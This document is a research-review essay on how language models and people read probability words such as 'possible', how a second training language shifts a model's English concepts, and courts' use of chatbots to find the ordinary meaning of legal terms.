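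Individual answers give a better idea of how few people are at the mean. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 Americans sentences in which a speaker believes it is "possible" or "almost certain" that, say, a friend has a leather jacket. Participants gave the speaker's probability in steps of 5. The researchers then scored each language model by the share of human answers its answer matched. For "almost certain", the best models matched 60.6%. For "possible", no model matched more than 15.4%, and several came close, so they had probably found the most common human answer. If so, at most about 15% of the answers were at any one number, including the one nearest the mean. The best score for "probable" was almost as low, at 15.7%. The score counts only exact matches, so it doesn't show how spread out the other answers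 were.

A much larger data set doesn't include "possible" but does include similar phrases. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz about 19 phrases, and Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulates the answers of 5,174 people. For "could happen", the mean was 39.7% and the median 40%. At most a tenth of people answered below 15%, and at least a tenth answered 60% or more. There was no large cluster near zero, and the mean was in the middle of the answers. Answers for "realistic possibility" varied more, with the middle 80% running from 25% to 80%. The mean was 57%, although British officials define the phrase as a 40% to 50% chance.

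A phrase can therefore be very vague without splitting people into two camps. Its mean is then at least close to how some readers interpret it. If "possible" is like "could happen" in this respect, the claim that its mean matches no one's interpretation is too strong.

Some of the spread may also come from people answering differently on different occasions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews that found people were consistent with themselves but differed from one another, and other studies that dispute this consistency. Context also affects how people interpret the word. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common.

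### Nineteen models and eleven expressions

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues compared answers from 19 models with the averages from 1990. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. For each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", the researchers asked each model ten times for just a number from 0 to 100 and ten times for a number with a short explanation.

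The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their average was close to the human average for most of the scale. Their answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost exactly right. But the prompt defined 0 as "definitely" not happening, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as definitely happening, so these three answers are weak evidence of how the models interpret words.

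The gap between models and humans was largest for "possible." The models averaged about 51, which is 14 points above the human mean, and they disagreed with one another more about this word than about any other.

The models' numbers for the other words, including "unlikely" and "improbable", were also somewhat higher than people's. Adding the averages for a word and its opposite can show this shift. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100 if the words were mirror images, but under the halving rule they add up to less, for example 70 + 15 = 85.

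| Pair | Human averages, 1990 | Online quiz, 2026 | 19 models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" + "likely" | 85 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| "improbable" + "probable" | 84 | 84.8 | 91.3 |

The models come closer than people do to treating the words as mirror images. For "unlikely" and "likely", though, using the answers from Kucharski's quiz removes more than half of the gap between models and people. Usage may have changed since 1990, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge, or the quiz may have attracted unusual people, since many participants were highly educated. For "improbable" and "probable", the gap is nearly the same with either set of human answers. The researchers also looked for a larger shift in negative words than in positive ones and found a difference of about 2 points, which they consider suggestive at most.

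A shift of a few percentage points is small compared with the differences between people. In the quiz, the middle 80% of answers for "unlikely" ran from 5% to 30%. A model's estimate can be above the human average and still match those of many readers.

When the researchers asked for explanations, most models gave more consistent answers, but the answers differed more from one model to another. It isn't clear that explaining caused this. The prompt asked for the number before the reason, so if a model followed that order, writing the explanation couldn't have changed its number, though it may have reasoned privately before answering. The longer instructions may account for some of the effect. They confused at least one model, gpt-oss-20b, which in several trials estimated how likely the prompt's text was to appear in ordinary writing.

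Several of the stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave much less consistent probabilities for "possible" when they had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues suggest that these models were then using several readings of the word instead of giving one default answer. If so, a model may have learned a mixture of human readings that its usual answer doesn't show. But ten answers per model are too few to distinguish two clusters from random variation, and the researchers did not test for clusters.

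### From numbers to words and back

The researchers also tested whether models use words the same way they read them. They gave a model a number, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. Each model did this 150 times. The error is the distance between the two numbers.

A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. A model that uses only k different numbers does best by dividing the scale into k equal bands and answering with the middle of the right band. Each band is 100/k wide, and a random point in it is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 different numbers, so its minimum was 1.7, and its actual error was 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 6.6. Four small models had errors of 26 to 28, worse than always answering 50.

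A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. Someone who always uses "possible" for 5% and reads it as 5% would have no error, but would still mislead a listener who takes it to mean 50%. The models also chose their own phrases, so they could avoid "possible".

Still, the upward shift can affect users if a model uses words roughly as it interprets them. When such a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", it may assign them a higher probability than the reader infers. Petridis and colleagues warn that this could give patients false reassurance.

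### Whose reading is 51?

The human benchmark consists of averages, so a model can match it without matching any reader. For many words this hardly matters. In the quiz, the mean for "likely" was 72.6, and the middle 80% of answers were between 60 and 85, so a model that gives the mean is within 13 points of most people's answers.

For "possible", a model whose answer is further from the mean may agree with more people. In the illustration with clusters at 5 and 50, an answer of 37 has the lowest squared error because it is the mean, but an answer of 51 is within a point of what 71% of people intend. If the clusters are real, the models are closer to the majority's reading than to the mean.

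Belem and colleagues found something similar across 14 expressions. A randomly chosen human answer matched 17.6% of the human answers on average, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 27.6%. GPT-4 matched 24.4%. Its answers also varied far less than people's, with the middle half for an expression spanning 1.2 points on average, against 15 for people. This stayed the same when the researchers used the probabilities GPT-4 gave to different numbers instead of only its top choice.

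The models' 51 could also be a default for when they lack context. In one explanation, GPT-5.4 nano gave even "impossible" a probability of 50%, on the grounds that it had no further context. The prompt's mention of a coin flip may have encouraged such answers, and Petridis and colleagues did not try other wordings.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that nerve damage is a "possible" complication of an operation, meaning a risk of about 5%. The patient thinks the doctor means 50%, and would refuse the operation if the risk were above 20%. The patient asks a chatbot what the doctor meant. If it answers 51%, it confirms the misunderstanding, and the patient refuses an operation they would have accepted at 5%. The patient would also refuse if it answered 37%, the human mean.

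If instead the doctor means 50% and the patient hears 5%, either answer from the chatbot corrects the patient. The mean lies between the two readings, but it has the same effect as the high one because the patient has to say yes or no and the mean is above their 20% limit.

The chatbot would do better to explain that people use "possible" for anything from a remote chance to an even one, and to suggest asking the doctor for a number. Most patients would probably welcome a number. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies and found that most participants preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples asked about their preference. They also found that patients read "rare" as about 10% on average, far above the 0.01% to 0.1% range in the European guidelines for drug labels.

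### When the model already has an opinion

A chatbot might also use what it knows about the operation. That helps a patient who wants to know the real risk, but it can distort the answer if the patient wants to know what the doctor meant.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish these questions. They showed sentences about speakers who were unsure of well-known facts to people and to ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. A speaker might believe it is "possible" that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, or that Tintoretto did. They asked how probable the speaker thought this was, so who actually painted it should not have affected the answer.

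For "possible", the models' estimates of the speaker's probability were 49.5 points higher when the statement was true than when it was false. For "uncertain", the difference was only about 6 points for most models. People's answers also depended on whether the statement was true, but much less.

A gap of 49.5 points is about equal to the distance between the two supposed human clusters. A model with this bias has no fixed reading of "possible". Its reading could match that of the low readers for claims it rejects and that of the high readers for claims it accepts. Petridis and colleagues presented each word without a statement, so their test could not detect this, and their figure of 51 may not hold for "possible" in a real sentence.

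The same bias can change how a model reports other people's views. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two imaginary studies whose authors thought their conclusion "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity causes climate change, but that the other study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. Caution about the second claim is reasonable, but readers of the headlines can't tell that the two groups of scientists were equally confident.

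### Probability words in other languages

Translation adds another source of disagreement. Rakotondravony and colleagues asked 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin to colour tiles in a grid of 100 to show what probability expressions meant. Participants imagined drawing a tile at random and winning a prize if it was orange. Only five of the 18 English expressions had no significant differences between languages, among them "almost certain" and "chances about even".

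The French word "possible" averaged 20 points below the English "likely", and the German "möglich" averaged 26 points below it. The translators had chosen these words as equivalents of "likely", so the result shows how a translation can turn a fairly confident statement into a much weaker one. It doesn't show that French or German speakers read "possible" differently from English speakers, because the English list did not include "possible".

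The researchers hired three translators for each language, and the translators often disagreed. For Mandarin, all three chose the same translation for only one of the 18 expressions. The Mandarin phrase they settled on for "implausible" produced the clearest split in the study. The answers formed two clusters, and the middle half of them spanned 91 points, so at least a quarter of the participants coloured 9 tiles or fewer and at least another quarter coloured 91 or more. This may be because the phrase, like "unbelievable" in English, can express either doubt or amazement.

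## English concepts in models that also learn another language

The translators who put English probability words into Mandarin sometimes changed the meaning. Most large language models learn English together with many other languages and use the same internal numbers for all of them. If English and Chinese texts associate wedding dresses with different colours, a model that learns from both could write English that reflects an association unusual among English speakers.

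### How text gives a word its position

Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe gave every word one fixed vector and placed words with similar contexts close together. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) explain the method with an example in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*. Someone who hears that Joe boiled water for tea in a "balak" can guess that a balak is a sort of kettle, because "kettle" often appears near the same words. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the vectors Bailey and colleagues used, "scientist" has a cosine of 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead".

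Many words have more than one use, such as "tie", which can mean a garment or a drawn match. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) worked out what vector such a word gets. They model text as drifting slowly from topic to topic, with each topic making related words more likely. The model implies that a word's vector can be computed by averaging the vectors of the words around each occurrence, averaging the results over all occurrences, and applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. For words not used to fit the transformation, the computed vector had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real GloVe vector.

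If a word has two uses, its contexts are a blend of two kinds. Its vector is then approximately

v = f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v₂,

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of occurrences of each use, and v₁ and v₂ are the vectors the two uses would have had as separate words.

The proof works whether one group uses the word both ways or two speech communities each use it their own way. Suppose three quarters of the occurrences of "football" in a corpus are American and one quarter are British, and the American and British senses have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pooled vector is (0.75, 0.25). Its cosine is 0.95 with the American sense and 0.32 with the British one. The two senses have a cosine of 0 with each other. Each sense is weighted by its number of occurrences, not its number of speakers, so someone who writes "football" ten times as often as another person has ten times the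 influence.

To test the formula, Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words by replacing two unrelated words in Wikipedia with one new word. With ten such pairs, the trained vector had a cosine of about 0.9 with the weighted average. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine was still above 0.7.

An average of single numbers doesn't show which numbers were averaged, since 30 could come from 10 and 50 or from 20 and 40. An average of lists of 300 numbers can preserve much more. Arora and colleagues found about 2,000 topic vectors that could reproduce the whole vocabulary, using at most five topics per word. The topics for "tie" included clothing, sports results, electrical wiring and, apparently by mistake, opera singers. In another test, the method picked out a word's true senses from 20 candidates about as well as non-native speakers of English.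 It found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its choices were correct. A pooled vector can therefore match none of a word's uses and still contain information about several of them.

### A new vector in every context

Modern language models also start with fixed vectors, but each layer then updates them using the surrounding text, so "football" gets one vector after a sentence about quarterbacks and another after a sentence about goalkeepers.

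Arora and colleagues describe a simple way to do this with fixed vectors. They weight each use by its probability in the given context instead of its overall frequency. In the football example, the odds start at three to one for the American sense. If the surrounding words are nine times as likely with the British sense, the odds become three to one for the British sense, and the vector changes from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.75). A language model learns its own way of using context rather than following this formula, but context can similarly undo much of the averaging, as it does when a model infers who is speaking.

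Even when a text is clearly in English, the model processes it with parameters shared between both languages, so the second language might affect the model's English concepts in ways that no clue in the text corrects.

### Forty matched models

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this by training 40 models from scratch. Existing models differ in data, size and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one language. The new models all had 310 million parameters and the same design and vocabulary of word pieces. They learned from text suited to children, including books, subtitles and transcribed conversations. Each bilingual model learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

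Models trained separately use different coordinates, like two maps of a city with north pointing in different directions. The researchers therefore rotated one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. Rotation preserves the distances and angles between a model's vectors, so it can't hide differences in how concepts relate to each other in the two models.

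They then compared 1,000 other English concepts, including foods, relatives, clothes and religious practices, on 50 contrasts such as red versus white, rice versus bread and sacred versus secular. For each contrast, they drew an arrow of length one, û, from one end to the other in each model. The product x·û gives the position of a concept with vector x along that arrow. The disagreement between models a and b on a contrast is

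D = the average over all concepts of |xₐ·ûₐ − x_b·û_b|.

Two English-only models also place concepts differently if they start from different random numbers. The researchers subtracted the average difference between such models to get ΔD, the extra difference when one model is bilingual. If a bilingual and an English-only model place concepts 2.5 units apart on average, and two English-only models place them 2.3 units apart, ΔD is 0.2.

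A bilingual model can't match an English-only model in both the amount of English it sees and its total training. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore made one comparison with equal amounts of English and another with equal total training. They ran each comparison twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with different ones.

| What the two models shared | English documents | Median ΔD | Average D between English-only models |
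|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 | 2.26 |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 | 2.26 |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 | 3.20 |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 | 3.20 |

ΔD was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons. The extra disagreement appeared by the first saved checkpoint, a sixth of the way through the longer training runs. On average, it was small where text enters the network, largest in the middle layers and smaller again near the output. This pattern remained when the researchers gave all vectors the same length, so longer vectors in some layers can't be the only cause.

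### How much did the second language change?

The extra disagreement is small, with medians between 7% and 17% of the disagreement between two English-only models. When the models saw the same amount of English in the same documents, the median was 0.16, slightly less than the standard deviation of the English-only comparisons, which was 0.18. Those comparisons came from only three pairs of training runs. The consistent direction across 32 comparisons is better evidence than the size of the effect, though the 32 comparisons aren't independent because the bilingual models share English-only reference models.

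Training time may also explain part of the effect. Disagreement between English-only models rises from 2.26 to 3.20 when their training doubles. In the two comparisons with equal amounts of English, the bilingual model trained for twice as long as the English-only one. In the other two, the bilingual model saw half as much English. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that neither difference alone explains all the results, but extra training could increase disagreement in the first pair of comparisons and less English could increase it in the second. Comparing English-only models trained for different lengths of time would show how large these effects are.

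The researchers emphasise that the effect is much larger in the vectors the model computes in context than in its fixed input vectors, with an average ΔD of 0.386 against 0.014. But ordinary disagreement is also more than 20 times larger in context. As a share of ordinary disagreement, the effect averages about 14% in context and 11% in the input vectors, so the contrast mostly disappears.

Different second languages could also shift the same English concept in opposite directions. In twelve examples, some bilingual models placed a concept nearer one end of a contrast than the English-only model did, and others placed it nearer the other end. We would expect this if each language brings its own associations, but chance would also produce many such cases. If the second language had no effect and the nine models, eight bilingual and one English-only, differed only randomly, the English-only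 model would be equally likely to have any of the nine positions along a contrast. Seven of those positions, or 78%, have bilingual models on both sides. Each bilingual model also came from a single training run, so the examples can't show that a given shift would happen again with the same language.

The effect is also not specific to culture. The average ΔD was 0.483 for 100 basic physical words, such as body parts, compared with 0.386 for the main set of concepts, so Mukherjee and colleagues describe the effect as a general change in the model's representations. They suggest that it could come from differences in word meaning, differences in which words occur together, or competition for the same parameters. Competition for parameters could move a concept without bringing it closer to how speakers of the other language see it.

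ΔD can't show whether the bilingual models average the two languages, because it measures how far a concept moves, not whether it moves towards its position in the other language. The experiment also compared the models with an English-only model, not with people. That model was trained on a small collection of children's text and isn't a typical English speaker, so moving away from it could mean moving closer to many real speakers. The researchers measured only internal vectors, not what the models write. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might keep its languages further apart or share more between them.

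### What languages have in common

Other studies have found that languages share a great deal of structure, which probably limits how far a second language pulls English concepts. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared three models, one trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, found the rotation that best matched two models on half of the sentences, and tested it on the other half. The correlation between the models' vectors, measured relative to untrained models, rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last. These correlations are modest, but the models had no text in common and had not been trained to translate.

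Models of different languages are thus most alike in their middle layers, which are also where a second language changes English concepts most. These findings are compatible. If the middle layers carry most of the information about meaning, both the similarities and the differences in meaning between languages would appear mostly there.

Zada and colleagues also used brain scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 29 French speakers listening to the same story. They trained a program to predict a listener's brain activity from the model of that listener's language. Its predictions also worked for speakers of the other two languages, though slightly less well. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* (Vargas and Just, 2022) examined 28 abstract words, such as "ethics" and "causality". Brain activity from speakers of English or Mandarin helped identify which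 word a speaker of the other language was thinking about. The average rank accuracy was 0.65, which puts the right word about tenth out of 28, while guessing would put it in the middle of the list on average. Some concepts differed between the languages, and the analysis included only 16 people.

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, estimates how much of a translation model's representation of concepts is shared across languages. The study used words for 101 basic concepts, such as natural phenomena and parts of the body, in 135 languages, and split each word's vector into four parts. The vector for the French word for "water" is the sum of the overall average, a part for water in any language, a part for French in general, and a remainder. When words were shown on their own, the concept part accounted for 44.7% of the variation, the language part for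 25.7%, and the remainder for 29.6%. The language part moves all French words together, so it doesn't change how French concepts relate to one another. The remainder includes anything particular to water in French, as well as noise. The shared part may be smaller for other words and models, because training on translation favors aligning languages and the concepts come from a list that linguists chose for its stability.

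How much languages differ also depends on which concepts one compares. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, studied 35 languages and found that relations between meanings vary less across languages within a domain than between domains. The relation between an apple and a pear should then be more similar across languages than the relation between an apple and a festival. Comparing a wedding dress with red and white also connects two domains, so such comparisons may involve the relations on which languages differ most.

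### Bilingual people also shift

If learning Chinese shifts a model's English concept, the result might match the concept of someone who speaks both languages. Psychologists have studied such shifts in people by asking them to name household containers. Containers that share one name in Dutch may be split between two names in French. A bilingual person could keep two separate naming systems, each identical to a monolingual speaker's, or merge them.

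Ameel and colleagues reported in 2005 that bilinguals partly merged the ways their two languages name objects. White, Malt and Storms repeated the experiment in *Convergence in the Bilingual Lexicon* (2017), which was preregistered and used 192 pictures instead of 73. They compared 32 monolingual Dutch speakers and 30 monolingual French speakers with 30 people who had grown up with one parent speaking each language. The bilinguals named every object in both languages. Their Dutch and French names divided up the objects more similarly than the monolinguals' names did, but the two naming systems remained distinct. The bilinguals rated their command of each language somewhat lower than the monolinguals rated theirs, so gaps in vocabulary may account for some of the difference between the bilinguals and the monolinguals.

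These bilinguals are real speakers who name things consistently, in a pattern that neither group of monolinguals uses. If a bilingual model's concepts lay between those of two monolingual communities in the same way, it would be wrong to conclude that they match no speaker.

The shift can also affect a first language in adulthood. *Bilingual Object Naming* (Fang, Zinszer and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of Mandarin speakers who moved to an English-speaking environment after age 15. The more English they used, the more their Mandarin naming differed from that of people who spoke only Mandarin. What happens in childhood is less clear. Storms, Ameel and Malt reported in 2015 that bilingual children's two naming patterns become more similar with age. In a commentary, White and co-authors argue that the patterns become less similar once one allows for young children's small vocabularies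 and inconsistent naming.

Fang and colleagues also built a small neural network to explain the merging in adults. It learned the features of the 73 original containers and the names that monolingual Dutch and French speakers had given them. The names were not labelled by language. The network formed links between Dutch and French words that were active at the same time, and these links made its naming in the two languages more similar. Pooling data from the two monolingual groups produced naming like that of bilingual adults, even though the network had not learned from any names given by bilinguals.

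The language models of Mukherjee and colleagues had far fewer chances to form such links. They never saw objects, and the researchers estimate that only about 0.09% of the non-English documents also contained a substantial amount of English. Nobody has yet given these models and bilingual people the same task, which would show whether they shift in the same direction. Even if they do, commercial models learn dozens of languages, more than anyone speaks, so a concept influenced by all of them may have no human counterpart.

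### One model for each writer

Most methods still estimate word meanings from pooled text, as Laurino and Wulff (2026), in *Individual Differences in Semantic Network Structure*, point out.

Johns (2024), in *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, built a separate model for each of 500 Reddit commenters, who had each written between 3.8 million and 32.3 million words. A word's position varied considerably from one person's model to another's. Part of this variation depended on how concrete the word was, how diverse its contexts were, and how people used it socially.

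Some of these differences have causes other than meaning. Someone who writes mainly about basketball will use "court" in different contexts than a lawyer does, though both know both senses. Vectors for rare words are also unreliable, even in a text of several million words. Building a model from each half of one person's comments and comparing the two would show how much variation comes from this noise.

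In the earlier *Grounding Computational Models of Language in the Social Environment*, Johns (2023) averaged word-similarity scores from 500 such models. The average fitted every set of human data tested better than the best individual model did. Averaging even a few users' models helped a lot, and averaging all 500 worked best. This is strong evidence for pooling, but data sets of this kind are usually averages too, so it doesn't show that the pooled scores suit each person. Testing that would require collecting ratings from the commenters themselves and checking whether the pooled model or each commenter's own model predicted them better. Johns's average also gives every user equal weight, while a model trained on pooled text gives more weight to people who write more.

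One set of pooled vectors can sometimes fit the judgments of groups with different experiences, provided researchers know whose judgments they are predicting. Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, used GloVe vectors to predict how similar 24 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people found pairs of verbs. For each group, they searched for the subset of the 300 numbers in each vector that gave the best predictions. With verbs of touch, such as "pat" and "rub", using these subsets raised the correlation with held-out judgments from 0.16 to 0.40 for blind people and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sighted people. The best subsets for the two groups were nearly the same for verbs like "twinkle" but overlapped less for verbs of motion and for verbs like "learn". The search didn't improve predictions for either group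 with verbs for the sounds of objects, such as "buzz".

Bailey and colleagues argue that the pooled text of millions of people is worth studying for its own sake. They call the meanings that emerge from it "collective concepts", which go beyond what any individual in the community thinks. In word vectors trained on 630 billion words of web text, words for people, such as "humanity" and "somebody", were closer to words for men than to words for women. The gap was 0.017 on the cosine scale, or a little under half a standard deviation. Words for women were also closer to stereotypically female traits than to stereotypically male ones, while words for men were about equally close to both.

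A single pooled figure can't show whether most writers lean slightly towards men when they write about people in general or a minority lean heavily. Bailey and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals, asked to think of a person, described men more often than women, so the collective concept probably resembles that of many individuals. Separate models for each writer, like those Johns built, could show how widespread the bias is.

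## Judges who ask a model for the ordinary meaning of a word

Bailey and colleagues describe "collective concepts" that belong to a community but not necessarily to any of its members. Courts in the United States look for something similar when they apply the ordinary-meaning rule. Judges read the words of a statute or contract as an ordinary speaker of English would, unless the text indicates a technical sense. The usual reason is that ordinary people have to understand and follow these texts. Judges therefore look to lay speakers rather than to the kind of experts who settle what "arthritis" means.

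Judges mostly rely on dictionaries and their own intuition to find a word's ordinary meaning, and they sometimes search large collections of text. Arbel (2025) notes in *The Generative Reasonable Person* that Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested polling 100 ordinary speakers. Surveys are slow and expensive, so courts rarely use them. One estimate puts the cost of a federal survey at $65,000. Asking a chatbot costs almost nothing, and some judges and scholars have proposed it as a substitute.

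### A trampoline, a robbery and a dog

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a claim by James Snell, whose insurance policy covered "landscaping". Snell had installed a ground-level trampoline with a retaining wall and a wooden edge, and a lawsuit alleged that a child was injured on it. The lower court consulted dictionaries and decided that this work was not landscaping. On appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom found that the definitions differed. Webster's defined the word in terms of plants, while Wikipedia included any activity that changes the visible features of land.

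A law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and got a broad definition that included paths, fences and water features. The clerk also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it can be. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, answered that the trampoline counts under a broad definition but not under one limited to plants, and that the choice is "a matter of opinion". *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints the full opinion, including Bard's answer.

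None of this affected the outcome. The court ruled for the insurer because Snell had stated in the insurance application that the work included no playground equipment. Newsom described the experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion that doesn't bind other courts, and proposed that judges consider models as one aid alongside dictionaries.

Newsom's main argument was that GPT-3.5 Turbo should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word because it had learned from at least 400 billion words, from novels to comment threads. He acknowledged that people with little internet access contribute less of this text. But even among people who are online, pooled text gives more weight to those who write more. Newsom's examples of sources on landscaping include professional web pages and advertisements, written by people who sell landscaping and may use the word more broadly than their customers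 do.

Newsom (2024) tried again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had received a longer sentence for having "physically restrained" a victim, although he had only threatened the victim with a gun. Earlier rulings required the court to uphold the sentence, but Newsom thought they were wrong about what the phrase meant. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning, ten times each.

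The 30 answers differed in wording but shared the idea, which Newsom called a "common core", that restraint requires bodily contact or some device or object. Newsom argued that a survey of every American would also produce varied answers with a common core, and that this core is the ordinary meaning.

However, a common core contains only what everyone includes. Everyone may think of handcuffs as physical restraint, but this doesn't show that most people would exclude a gun pointed at someone who is too afraid to move. Newsom deliberately asked for a definition, not a verdict on the facts, so most of the answers don't address the disputed case. A couple came closer by contrasting physical restraint with verbal commands. The answers also came from only three models, which is like surveying three people if, as Nguyen and Rosseel suggested, asking one model repeatedly is like asking one person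 repeatedly.

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals used ChatGPT to discuss common knowledge, not the meaning of a word. Niya Ross had left a dog in a parked car for over an hour on a day that reached 98°F (37°C). The majority overturned Ross's animal cruelty conviction because prosecutors had not proved that this particular dog suffered or would have suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, had asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in such conditions is harmful and got an unequivocal yes. Its answer about an older case, in which a German shepherd had spent about five hours in the cold, was much less definite.

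The majority responded by asking ChatGPT about another of the court's earlier cases. ChatGPT valued a used car at $3,000 to $5,000, although the court had ruled that the evidence didn't prove it was worth even $1,000. Both the majority and Deahl doubted that ChatGPT is a good proxy for common knowledge. Deahl noted that ChatGPT could name the forty-first element of the periodic table. Because a model can produce facts that most people don't know, its answer may be correct without showing what ordinary people think.

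*The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) examines whether courts can use models to interpret insurance policies. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

### 138 insurance disputes

Newsom's argument assumes that a model can turn the many uses of a word in its training data into an accurate description of its meaning. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Prompting from the bench*. They think a model asked about a word probably draws on definitions and discussions of words, which show what people say about language rather than how they use it. If so, ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" is closer to another dictionary entry than to a survey of usage.

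They tested models against human judgments that Waldon and colleagues had collected on 138 invented insurance disputes. Each dispute quotes a definition from a policy and describes a loss. In one, the policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages a navigation system that was in the car. The 1,346 participants (1,338 elsewhere in the same paper) said whether the policy covered the loss, or that they couldn't decide. Each dispute received about 30 judgments. The majority favoured coverage in 84 disputes and opposed it in 54.

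Purushothama and colleagues gave the same disputes to GPT-4 and 14 open models with at most 70 billion parameters. They chose open models with little or no post-training because Newsom's argument is about what models learn in pretraining. All 15 are far behind today's models.

The researchers used the probabilities that each model gave to the first word of its answer. They added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", did the same for "no", and subtracted the second total from the first. The difference, Δ, runs from −1 for a certain no to 1 for a certain yes. If a model's probabilities reproduced the human split exactly, the share of people who favour coverage would be

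share = 0.5 + 0.5Δ,

so a Δ of 0.1 would correspond to a split of 55 to 45. Three other ways of calculating the score gave similar results.

The researchers measured how well each model's scores fitted the human answers using R², the share of the variation in human answers between disputes that a straight line through the model's scores accounts for. With the question wording that suited each model best, GPT-4 reached 0.60, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions reached 0.52. The same Llama model without that training reached 0.25, and no other model exceeded 0.27. At least for Llama, there is no sign that this training spoiled a good estimate of human opinion.

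GPT-4's scores were also too extreme. The fitted line has a slope of 0.26, about half what it should be, and predicts an even split among people at a Δ of −0.25. It therefore predicts that a little over 80% of people thought a policy covered the loss when GPT-4 was certain that it did, and about 30% when GPT-4 was certain that it didn't.

The researchers also used GPT-4's scores to predict the majority's answer. With a cut-off they chose using the human answers, the predictions were right in 83% of disputes, while always answering yes would have been right in 61%. They consider an error rate of one in six too high for a court. Some of the errors may come from the human data, though. If 55% of all Americans favoured coverage in a dispute, a random sample of 30 would have a majority against it about 23% of the time and be tied about 12% of the time.

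In one insurance dispute, GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. An artist had filled a bathtub with paint, and the paint damaged the walls when the tub cracked. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". The prompt told GPT-4 to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub seems to be one. People may have rejected the claim because paint isn't water. If so, GPT-4 went wrong partly because the prompt focused on the wrong words.

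Purushothama and colleagues asked models about each dispute in nine ways. For example, they reversed the order of "yes or no", or asked whether the policy did not cover the loss or whether the model disagreed with a statement. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same judgment all nine times. Tossing a coin for every answer would have produced about eight, but the models weren't necessarily guessing. A model that always says yes reverses its judgment whenever the question changes from "covered" to "not covered", and three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the basic wording.

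GPT-4 was more consistent, giving the same judgment for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the disputes. Random answers would be that consistent in only about 25 disputes. Some of the wordings are hard for people too, such as one asking whether they disagree that somebody is not covered.

Newer models may have mostly stopped changing their answers when a question is reworded. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively stable across wordings, but that its answers still didn't follow human judgments closely enough. A model, like any single speaker, can be consistent without representing the population.

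*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) provides more evidence that models resemble single speakers, using data that the legal scholar Jonathan Choi collected. The answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points from the mean human answer, and the typical person's was 21 to 23 points from it. A model that gave the average answer would have been much closer. It also reports that models disagree with one another much less than people do, so asking several models is a poor substitute for asking several people.

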